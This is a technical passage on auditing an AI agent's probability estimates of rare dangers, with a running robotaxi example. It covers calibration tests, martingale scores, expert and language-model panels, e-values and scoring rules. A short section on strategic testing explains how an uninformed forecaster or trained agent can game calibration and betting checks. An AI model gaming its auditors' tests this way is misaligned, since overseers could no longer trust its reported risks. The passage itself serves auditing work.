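The auditor also has to allow for random variation, since many models give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured this variation for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked every question twice and calculated how much inconsistency the variation alone would produce. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times that amount, so most of the inconsistency was real. Its probabilities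 for three labels, exactly one of which had to apply, added up to 1.14 on average.

Jev would be hard to test on rare dangers, because it reports only two decimal places. Li and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which it never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. If that holds for emergencies, its lowest possible estimate is 0.01, twenty times the robotaxi's estimate of 0.0005. Li and colleagues' log-odds measure also treats anything below 0.01 as 0.01, so 0.0005 and 0.002 would count as equal.

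Passing every such check proves little about accuracy. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.0003 to a child stepping out, 0.0002 to an adult, 0.0005 to anyone and 0.9995 to nobody, counting at most one person per pass. These probabilities are consistent with each other, but so are 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.002 and 0.998. If the second set is the reasonable one, the agent's first three probabilities are each a quarter of what they should be, even though its estimates are coherent.

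### Changes of belief that an auditor can predict

An agent revises its estimate as a situation develops, and these revisions allow another check. Suppose an agent puts the probability of an event at 30% and is about to receive evidence that will move its estimate to 60% with probability 1/3 or to 15% with probability 2/3. Its average future estimate is (1/3 × 60%) + (2/3 × 15%) = 30%, the same as its current one. If the average were higher, the agent would already have reason to raise its estimate. A rational agent therefore can't expect new evidence to raise or lower its estimate on average, which is called the martingale property.

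He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test by fitting a straight line to many changes of belief:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error.

The Martingale Score is the fitted slope β₁. It should be zero, because the prior belief shouldn't predict the change in belief. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, whatever the evidence. The researchers call this belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that beliefs start out too extreme and then move back toward the middle.

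They tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model rated how strongly the reasoning supported a conclusion at each step. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive slopes. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.037, an estimate that starts at 90% gains about 3 percentage points per step relative to one that starts at 10%, which can add up over many steps.

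Scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. Models with a score near zero did slightly better than guessing, and those near 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues say they did not demonstrate this link for the conference decisions, possibly because acceptance is a noisy standard of truth. The ratings are another weak point, because mistaking a more assertive tone for a stronger belief would by itself produce a positive slope. However, other models and two human raters broadly agreed with the ratings.

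One emergency doesn't provide enough changes of belief for the test, but a driving log may hold thousands of similar passes, with several new estimates a second. Such a log is easy to misread when the danger is rare. On a pass where nobody steps out, a sensible estimate starts at some small probability and ends at zero, so the change is exactly minus the prior and the slope is −1. The average change returns to zero only when the log includes the rare passes on which somebody steps out and the estimate jumps towards 1. A few hundred uneventful passes would therefore make a rational agent look badly biased. The test also can't detect a constant error of scale. If every estimate is a quarter of what it should be, the changes are also a quarter of the proper size and still average zero.

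### Experts tested on known answers

To find an error of scale, the auditor needs estimates from outside the agent and has to decide whose to trust. One way to decide is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, published in 1991, in which the auditor tests experts on seed questions whose answers the auditor knows but the experts don't. In a robotaxi audit, the auditor might ask how many of last year's recorded passes on another street involved a pedestrian stepping out.

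Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, describe the procedure. For each quantity, an expert states three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, and for a calibrated expert the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N seed questions, bin probabilities pₖ and observed shares sₖ, the analyst calculates

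2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

With ten seed questions, the usual number, an expert whose bins contain 0, 5, 5 and 0 of the answers scores about 0.55. An expert whose ranges are too narrow, so that the bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, scores about 0.002. The analyst multiplies each calibration score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, drops experts below a cutoff, and averages the remaining forecasts, weighted by these products. The second expert's forecasts will barely count unless that expert's ranges are vastly more informative than the first's.

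Such failures are common. Nane and Cooke analysed 6,761 forecasts from 526 experts in 49 studies and found that the true values clustered at the extreme ends of the experts' ranges.

The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. If one unexpected event affects several of the answers, a well-calibrated expert will miss all of them together and look incompetent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. It also finds that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. An auditor who took every seed question from the same city in the same rainy month would have this problem, and adding more questions of the same kind would help less and less. Calleo calculates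 that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

### Language models as the expert panel

Human panels take months to organise, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) weighted models by their performance on seed questions in each subject, using the average log score in place of Cooke's calibration test. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, a panel of seven models of mixed quality answered 83.8% of questions correctly with equal weights and 87.8% with the seed-based weights. The best model alone scored 88.0%, so the weighting mostly made up for including weaker models. With a panel of three strong models, the gain was about half as large.

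Nane and Cooke would object to the log score here. They describe two imaginary forecasters of rain, one of whom is perfectly calibrated. The other says 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% on days when it rains 1% of the time, and makes the same kind of error when rain is likely. The second forecaster still gets better log and Brier scores, because those forecasts separate wet days from dry ones more sharply. That may be fine for choosing answers on a test, but an auditor who needs the number itself should be more worried about a forecaster who says 5% when the frequency is 1%.

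*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) comes closer to what an auditor would do. The Delphi method has experts make estimates independently, read a summary of one another's reasons and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds, and another instance wrote the summaries. In one experiment, on melting ice sheets, they pooled the estimates using Cooke's method but with equal weights, so the panel members' influence did not depend on how well they answered seed questions.

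The researchers tested accuracy by having panels of AI models estimate known success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, using a single round of estimates. When given the other agents' results, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced estimates that correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for using the average of the other agents. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and tests, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one set and below zero on the other two, so the estimates depended on that information. On a question about malware with no known answer, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

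The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the tasks. An average error of 5 percentage points is also a hundred times the robotaxi's estimate of 0.0005, so results on success rates between 0 and 100% can't show whether such a panel could distinguish 0.0005 from 0.002.

When asked about ransom payments, most of the panels' simulated experts estimated the average over all successful attacks, but the question meant the average among victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found this mistake by reading the experts' reasons, and with a clearer question, GPT-5.1's estimate came within 6% of the human median. An auditor would see the same kind of false disagreement if a panel estimated the probability of a collision and the agent had estimated the probability of a pedestrian stepping out.

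### Scoring a forecast against other forecasts

Seed questions show who is reliable in general. Surrogate scoring goes further and tries to score the forecasts themselves when nobody knows the answers. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, replace the true outcome y with a stand-in z that is sometimes wrong, then correct for its errors. Let e₀ be the probability that z is 1 when the truth is 0, and e₁ the probability that z is 0 when the truth is 1. If S is an ordinary score such as the Brier score, a forecast x receives

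[(1 − e₀)·S(x, 1) − e₁·S(x, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when z = 1, and

[(1 − e₁)·S(x, 0) − e₀·S(x, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when z = 0.

Suppose x is 30%, e₀ is 0.1 and e₁ is 0.2. The Brier score would be 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't. The surrogate score is 0.604 when z = 1 and 0.033 when z = 0. If the event happened, z is 1 with probability 0.8, and the average surrogate score is 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.49, the same as the true score. If the event didn't happen, the average is 0.09, which also equals the true score.

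The stand-in can come from other forecasters. For example, the auditor can draw z at random with their average forecast as its probability. The auditor then estimates the error rates from patterns across many questions. This works only if the forecasters' errors are independent given the true outcome. For rare events, even a small error in e₀ can distort the correction. Suppose the true probability is 0.0005, e₁ is 0.2, and the auditor believes that e₀ is 0.001 when it is really 0.0022. The corrected probability will then be about 0.002, so an error of 0.0012 in e₀ makes a correct estimate look four times too low.

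Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested surrogate scoring and four related methods on 14 collections of human forecasts. They used each method to pick the forecasters who appeared best, then averaged only those forecasters' answers. On a Brier scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the selected groups averaged 0.22 to 0.23, against 0.29 for the average of everyone. But in one collection, where the majority was right on only 62% of the questions, all five selected groups scored between 0.52 and 0.54, while the plain average scored 0.47 and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.50. A method that rewards forecasters for resembling their peers can pick the wrong people when many of the peers are wrong.

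Reciprocal scoring asks people to predict what other forecasters will say and rewards them for getting close. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this could produce honest answers because, if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. In an experiment reported in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), people randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as people rewarded under a proper scoring rule for predicting real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. The argument is weaker for language models, because models that have all read the same widely published figure could converge on it without estimating anything.

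### Equally accurate models that disagree

When an agent's estimate comes from a statistical model, the auditor can train other models on the same data and compare their estimates for the same case. Models that are equally accurate overall often assign quite different risks to the same person, a phenomenon called predictive multiplicity.

When events are rare, two models can give very different estimates and still get nearly the same average score. In the earlier example, replacing an estimate of 0.0005 on every pass with 0.002 outside schools at drop-off time and 0.00033 elsewhere would improve the average Brier score by only 0.00000025, or 0.05%. That is too small to notice in most tests, even though the two models differ by a factor of four outside schools at drop-off time, where the difference matters most.

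The auditor can turn this into a range by training many models with different methods and inputs, keeping those with close to the best accuracy, and comparing their estimates for the pass in question. If the estimates run from 0.0003 to 0.003, the data don't rule out the agent's 0.0005. If they run from 0.0015 to 0.003, the agent's estimate is hard to defend. The range depends on how close to the best accuracy a model has to be to be kept, so the auditor should fix that margin before seeing the results.

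Past outcomes can narrow the range. Roth and Tolbert observe that two models can't both be right about a large group of disputed cases. A procedure called Reconcile uses this observation. The auditor collects the cases on which one model's estimate exceeds the other's by more than some tolerance ε, and compares each model's average estimate with how often the event happened. At least one model's average must be off by ε/2 or more. The auditor corrects that model's estimates for the group by the size of this error, then looks for another disputed group.

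Each correction lowers the corrected model's average squared error by at least με²/4, where μ is the group's share of all cases. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop, and when it does the models agree within ε on almost every case. For example, in 20,000 recorded passes outside schools, an estimate of 0.0005 implies 10 people stepping out and one of 0.002 implies 40, so a count of 38 would clearly favour the higher estimate.

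Rare events require a tiny tolerance, since the two robotaxi models already count as agreeing at ε = 0.01. A smaller ε requires much more data. Agreement on "almost every case" may also not cover the case under audit, if that case belongs to a group too small to test. And models can agree and all be wrong if none of them received some relevant fact, such as an opening car door.

### When the forecasters share their errors

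Outside estimates are most useful when their errors are independent. If every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts is as good as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five forecasters are worth 1.7 and 241 are worth 2.0.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times that of the models' answers.

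An auditor who took the models' range as the limits of reasonable opinion would reject the views of a large share of the people who study the subject. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect an average of what humans have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Averages vary less than the opinions that go into them, so the models' narrow range isn't evidence that their estimates are better informed. The range is even narrower among newer models, which Kauk notes could come from more shared training data or similar alignment methods. It would also fit a growing understanding among the models of what they can do, but Kauk says the survey doesn't show this and leaves the question open.

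That question has no known answer, so the survey can't show whether the models are wrong together, but Zheng and Zhang's test results can. They counted how often a panel's majority vote was wrong with more than 70% of the votes behind it. For a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), that requires all three to choose the same wrong option, which happened on 3.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions. If each model erred independently on 15% of the questions, all three would be wrong together on only 0.34%, and would choose the same wrong option even less often. Some of the shared errors may occur because some questions are hard for everyone, and some may be mistakes in the answer key. Except where the key is mistaken, an auditor who relied on the unanimous vote would have been misled.

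Giving one model several personalities adds very little independence, so a five-member panel on a single model is closer to one forecaster than to five. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware experiment, estimates from different simulated experts on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after the experts read the summary. Estimates from the same simulated expert on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards.

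Human experts also tend to be wrong on the same questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets that Nane and Cooke reanalysed, 18 of the 20 experts gave a 95th percentile at or below the true answer to one seed question. Checking whether the experts agreed on that question would not have revealed the error. Across the study, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell within the experts' ranges, and differences between experts explained less than 2%.

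The auditor can use seed questions to count how often panel members make the same mistake, and discount their agreement accordingly. It also helps to include a source independent of the models' training data, such as pedestrian counts from the street. Lorenz and Fritz found that disagreement in the first round, and between different underlying models, was a better guide to uncertainty than the spread of the final estimates. An auditor should therefore record each estimate before the forecasters see one another's answers.

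## What a single outcome can show

An auditor may have an outside estimate of the risk that differs from the robotaxi's, such as 0.002 against 0.0005. The outcome of the pass then favours whichever estimate gave it the higher probability. The likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under one estimate divided by its probability under the other, measures how strongly the outcome favours that estimate.

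If a pedestrian stepped out, the likelihood ratio is 0.002/0.0005 = 4 in favour of the auditor's figure. Someone who had found the two figures equally credible should now be 80% confident in the auditor's. If nobody stepped out, the ratio is 0.998/0.9995, or about 0.9985. This shifts the odds towards the robotaxi's figure by about 0.15%, so the same person's confidence in the auditor's figure would fall from 50% to 49.96%.

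The auditor has to choose the rival probability before learning the outcome. An auditor who had already seen the pedestrian could choose a probability of 1 and report a ratio of 2,000.

### Betting against the estimate

A likelihood ratio is also the factor by which a bet multiplies its stake, called the betting score. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) proposes treating a forecaster's probabilities as prices, so that a sceptic may buy any payoff for its expected value under those probabilities. Here the auditor pays $1 for a payoff of $4 if somebody steps out and $0.9985 if nobody does. The price is fair by the robotaxi's estimate, since 0.0005 × 4 + 0.9995 × 0.9985 ≈ 1. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive, so even a pedestrian stepping out, with a score of 4, falls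 short of the lowest of these thresholds.

Statisticians call such a payoff an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A true hypothesis therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of producing an e-value of 20 or more. A result in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) shows that the size of the e-value depends on which hypothesis the auditor tests. The factor of 4 is evidence against the claim that the true probability was 0.0005 or lower. If the auditor instead tests whether the robotaxi's estimate would earn at least as good an average Brier score as the auditor's, the denominator becomes the midpoint of the two estimates, 0.00125, and the pedestrian yields an e-value of only 1.6. For the log score, the e-value is about 1.85. One pedestrian is therefore better evidence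 that the robotaxi's estimate was too low than that the auditor's is an improvement.

The auditor learns even less from a losing bet because, as Shafer points out, a low score may only mean that the sceptic chose a poor alternative. The auditor can also calculate the stake's typical growth beforehand, as the exponential of the expected logarithm of the score. If 0.002 is right, this is a factor of 1.0013 for one pass, so a single pass could not be expected to settle the question.

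The rule that a bet must be declared in advance is a problem for audits that begin with an accident. If auditors examine only passes on which somebody stepped out, every pass yields a factor of 4, even against an estimate that was exactly right. Auditors therefore have to select passes by a rule that doesn't depend on their outcomes, and count the incident as one pass among the rest. They also need a reason for their choice of bet. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objects that Shafer's scheme allows endless scores and asks for a justification tied to the goals of the study. Auditors can supply one by betting on a probability that would have changed the decision, which for the robotaxi means any probability above 0.001.

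Bets become more informative when they accumulate. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, whether to forecast rain or temperature. A sceptic who starts with $1 and reinvests everything can still build a case against him, because the betting scores multiply. Suppose a medical agent handles three unrelated cases:

| Agent's estimate | Auditor's estimate | Did the harm occur? | Betting score | Stake so far |
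|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Yes | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 20% | No | 0.84 | 2.53 |
| 20% | 50% | Yes | 2.50 | 6.32 |

The auditor may stop or continue at any point. If the agent's estimates are right, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, however long the betting lasts. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains this guarantee. Conventional tests lack it. In one of Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had a 12% rate when the analyst could also stop at any of three interim checks. However, e-values need more data to detect a real fault.

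Simple multiplication also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next bet. A medical agent may make ten more decisions before anyone learns how the first patient fared. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes how to correct for such delays by adjusting the stopping rule or the bets. *Bet on Features* (2026) audits quantile forecasts using bets tied to particular features of the cases, so a large win also shows where the forecaster goes wrong. A robotaxi auditor could likewise keep a separate account for passes outside schools.

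### The Brier and log scores on the same pair

The difference between two estimates' log scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. With base-2 logarithms, which give scores in bits, the robotaxi's estimate scores 10.97 if somebody steps out and the auditor's scores 8.97. The difference is 2 bits, so the likelihood ratio is 2² = 4. The Brier score has no such link to the likelihood ratio, and it behaves very differently on rare events.

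The excess score of a forecast is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the true probability. Write π for the true probability and x for the forecast. The excess Brier score is

(π − x)²

and the excess log score is

π log₂(π/x) + (1 − π) log₂((1 − π)/(1 − x)).

If the truth is 0.002, the scores compare as follows.

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
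| 0.0005 | 0.00000225 | 0.0018 |
| 0.005 | 0.000009 | 0.0017 |
| 0 | 0.000004 | infinite |

Forecasting the true probability gives an expected Brier score of 0.001996 and an expected log score of 0.0208 bits. The robotaxi's fourfold underestimate worsens the Brier score by 0.11% and the log score by about 9%. The increase in the expected Brier score depends only on the difference between the forecast and the true probability, so it is the same 0.00000225 for a forecast of 50.15% when the true probability is 50%, a mistake that would hardly ever matter. If the event becomes ten times rarer and the forecast stays four times too low, the increase in the log score shrinks about tenfold and the increase in the Brier score a hundredfold.

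The bottom rows of the table show a worse problem, which is that the Brier score ranks a forecaster who rules out the danger altogether above one who gives it a probability of 0.005. In *The problem with the Brier score* (2004), Jewson calls this a mistake and concludes that the score should not be used to choose between forecasts because it encourages very small or zero probabilities. That conclusion is too strong for events of ordinary frequency, but it's fair for emergencies. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) takes a similar but milder view, suggesting the log score for alarm systems in which overconfidence may lead to deaths.

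The log score gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens, but that penalty may take many passes to appear. If the true probability of a pedestrian is 0.002 per pass, a forecaster that always says zero has a better than even chance of keeping a perfect score for 346 passes. After the first pedestrian, its average penalty is infinite, and no later forecast can lower it. Auditors can avoid the infinity by treating zero as some small number, but the number they choose then sets the penalty, which is 13.3 bits for 0.0001 and 19.9 bits for 0.000001. It is simpler to report any forecast of zero as a fault in its own right.

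Neither score rescues the single case, since both favour 0.0005 over 0.002 on any pass where nobody steps out.

### Pooling emergencies that have little in common

An agent may never face the same emergency twice, but its probabilities can still be added up. Forty unlike emergencies, each given a 15% chance of harm, should produce about six harmful events, provided that the agent's own response did not prevent any. If the estimates were right and the cases independent, the probability of one event or none is

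0.85⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.15 × 0.85³⁹ ≈ 1.2%.

Twelve events or more would be equally surprising, and would suggest that the agent had been underestimating the danger.

The estimates need not be equal. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, describe a test by Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid that handles any mixture. With xᵢ for each estimate, yᵢ for its outcome (1 or 0) and wᵢ for a weight that the auditor fixes before the outcome, it calculates

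Z = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) / √(Σ wᵢ² xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)),

which over many cases follows a standard normal distribution if the estimates are right. One event in the forty emergencies gives Z = −2.2. The weights let the auditor look for a particular fault, for instance by giving more weight to cases where a rival forecast was higher than the agent's. Without them, an agent that gave everyone 15% would pass with six events, even if the six patients concerned had been obviously dying.

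The normal approximation fails badly for rare events, so the auditor should calculate their probabilities exactly. If one pedestrian steps out during forty passes with an estimate of 0.0005 each, Z is 6.9, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a trillion under the normal curve. The actual probability of at least one pedestrian is 2%.

Dependence between cases can mislead just as badly. The test remains valid when an estimate draws on earlier outcomes, but not when forty patients all fall ill in the same outbreak. Suppose the forty emergencies were eight groups of five, and either everyone in a group came to harm or nobody did. The chance of one event or none would then be 0.85⁸, or 27%, so the result that looked damning would not be unusual.

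Lai and colleagues also object to testing whether forecasts are perfect. No real forecaster is perfect, so a test on a large enough sample will always reject the hypothesis, without showing how large the errors are. They prefer a confidence interval for the average loss. Their simplest version replaces the unknown variance π(1 − π) with its largest possible value, 1/4. This is safe, but it makes the interval about 11 times too wide when the true probability is 0.002.

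### The score the agent expected

A raw score is hard to interpret because easy cases earn good scores. Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* suggests comparing it with the score the forecaster should have expected if its own probabilities were right. For the Brier score, this is x(1 − x), where x is the forecast probability, or 0.1275 for each of the forty emergencies. If the event occurs in six of them, the actual average score is also 0.1275. The average is 0.2325 if the event occurs in twelve and 0.04 if it occurs in one.

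The last result looks excellent, but it comes from estimates that were much too high. A realised score far better than expected is a warning sign too, since it means that the forecaster was underconfident. The algebra shows what the check actually measures. For one case, the realised score minus the expected score is

(1 − 2x)(y − x) for the Brier score, and

ln((1 − x)/x) · (y − x) for the log score.

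The log and Brier versions of the check both multiply the difference between outcome and estimate by a weight that depends on the estimate. When every estimate is 15%, the weight is constant, so the check amounts to counting events. When estimates vary, the log version gives more emphasis to rare dangers. Its weight is 7.6 for an estimate of 0.05% and 1.7 for 15%, while the Brier weights are 0.999 and 0.7.

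At 50% both weights are zero. A forecaster who always says 50% expects a Brier score of 0.25 and receives 0.25 whatever happens, so it passes the comparison perfectly even if it knows nothing about the events. Metaculus Journal acknowledges this flaw. The comparison is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and a forecaster can cheat it.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

The same weakness extends well beyond this check. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, as long as they choose their forecasts partly at random.

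Foster and Vohra's later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof. It treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including the odds of any random choices, it could calculate the correct probability each day, round it to one of a fixed set of values and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games then implies that a single randomised strategy is nearly calibrated against every opponent, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy.

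Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 from calibration to a very broad class of tests. His theorem applies when

- the test gives a verdict after a finite number of cases,
- a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with high probability, say 99%, whatever process generates the events, and
- the forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

Under these conditions, some strategy lets an uninformed forecaster pass with the same 99% probability, whatever the sequence of outcomes. A test based on one robotaxi pass may fail an estimate of 0.0005 if a pedestrian appears, because a correct forecaster would see that only once in 2,000 passes. But it can never fail an estimate of 50%, because a correct forecaster would see each outcome half the time. An uninformed forecaster can therefore always pass by saying 50%. A robotaxi that did this would slow beside every queue, so its driving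 would reveal the strategy. Passing a test over many cases takes a cleverer strategy, but one always exists.

Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing". The results matter even if an AI agent doesn't intend to cheat, because training that rewards good calibration scores will favour whatever forecasts earn them. Betting tests are vulnerable too, since an agent that knew the auditor would bet on 0.002 could announce 0.002 itself, and the bet would break even. Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem in theory either. Foster and Vohra note that a secret test amounts to a random choice among known tests, and the theorem covers such mixtures.

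### Rival forecasters and narrower assumptions

One way to restore the auditor's power is to judge the forecaster's whole theory, including what it would have forecast after events that never happened. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of this kind that no random strategy can be sure of passing. Such a test suits AI agents better than human experts, because an auditor with a copy of the agent's software can run it on invented histories. But Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant forecaster would probably fail, or that a passing theory must be close to the truth. Foster and Vohra add that tests of this kind can take an extremely long time to reject anyone.

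A more practical approach is to restrict which theories are allowed. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, assume that the order of the cases carries no information, so every reordering of the sequence is equally probable. Their test then needs only the actual forecasts and outcomes, and an uninformed forecaster cannot guarantee passing it. The assumption may be reasonable for similar robotaxi passes. It is false if, say, the software or the traffic changes halfway through, and a correct forecaster could then fail the test.

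Comparing rival forecasters requires no such assumption. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts, so disputed cases count against at least one forecaster, as in the Reconcile procedure. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, it passes, and an uninformed rival fails for all but a small set of possible processes (small in a topological sense, not necessarily in probability). The test sorts forecasts into equal intervals and treats forecasts in neighbouring intervals as agreeing, so it would need more than 1,000 intervals to tell 0.0005 from 0.002.

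The comparison is less reassuring when no forecaster knows the truth. A stricter version of the test stops two ignorant forecasters from passing together on nearly all sequences, but it sometimes rejects a correct one. It also assumes that forecasters cannot coordinate their random choices. If they could, they might act as a single forecaster, so copies of the same model would be poor rivals.

All of these tests need stated probabilities. An auditor has a harder task when the only evidence is what the agent did, what a rival system recommended and how the chosen action turned out. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) analyses this problem for repeated decisions. If the agent and the rival choose simultaneously, a scoring test can identify the better informed one in the long run. A test also exists if the rival commits first and there is one safe option and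 one risky option, which is roughly the robotaxi's choice between slowing and keeping its speed. No scoring test works if the agent acts first and the rival responds, which is the usual order in a review after an accident.

Even a test that works can make the agent's decisions worse. Choosing at random between two options would secure half of the best achievable welfare. Babichenko proves that, if the agent cares only about winning the comparison, no scoring test that identifies the better informed party can secure more than that.

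## Testing estimates of rare events across many cases

A robotaxi fleet drives past many stopped queues, so an auditor can collect thousands of estimates like the disputed one and compare them with what happened. The most familiar check is whether the estimates are calibrated overall, but software can pass it and still badly underestimate a rare danger. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the software gives 0.0005 on every pass when the true figure is 0.002, its expected calibration error is 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points. That would be excellent for a weather forecaster, but here the estimate is a quarter of the true risk, and that difference decides whether the car slows down.

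Errors can also cancel out. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, simulated forecasts for two equally common kinds of case, with errors in opposite directions. The pooled forecasts were calibrated, so a standard recalibration method had nothing to correct. Forecasts above the threshold that mattered were still off by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

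### Judging forecasts only by the disasters

It is tempting to test the agent only on the cases that ended badly. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed with a simulation why this backfires. Each outcome was a number drawn from a bell curve whose centre varied from case to case, and the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1 overall. The perfect forecaster knew the centre each time. The unconditional forecaster knew only the overall distribution. The extremist knew the centre but always added 2.5 to it, so it predicted something extreme almost every time. These are their average log scores, where lower is better:

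| Forecaster | All cases | Largest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall and the best on the extreme cases. The log score is proper when it covers every case, but it stops being proper once the outcome decides which cases count. If g(y) is the true probability density and w(y) the weight that the auditor gives to outcome y, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting

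f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

instead of g(y). When only disasters count, this is the distribution of outcomes given that a disaster happened. For a yes/no danger, it is a probability of 1. An auditor who scored robotaxis only on passes where somebody stepped out would therefore give first place to software that always predicted a pedestrian.

The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster also won on the extreme cases when the centre of the bell curve almost determined the outcome, but emergencies are rarely that predictable.

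Lerch and colleagues use the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, as an example of how the public judges forecasters. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison after a trial over the failure to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A seismologist could avoid such a trial by predicting an earthquake every week.

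An auditor should select cases by the agent's forecast or by a rule fixed beforehand. For example, the auditor could take every pass on which the software estimated a probability between 0.0003 and 0.001 that someone would step out, whether or not anyone did. If the software is calibrated, its estimates in that group will match how often people stepped out. The auditor could also take every pass outside a school at drop-off time, but this is a harder test because the software must have properly accounted for the time and place.

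### What scoring rules miss in the tail

Scoring every case avoids the dilemma, but ordinary outcomes then dominate the average. This matters most when the agent forecasts a quantity, such as how fast a collision would be or how far a patient's blood pressure will fall. A common score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. A weighted version gives more weight to the thresholds of interest:

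∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the threshold z, and every case counts whatever its outcome, so the rule remains proper. In the simulation, with weight only on thresholds above the 95th percentile, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The forecasters are again in the right order, although the first two scores are barely distinguishable.

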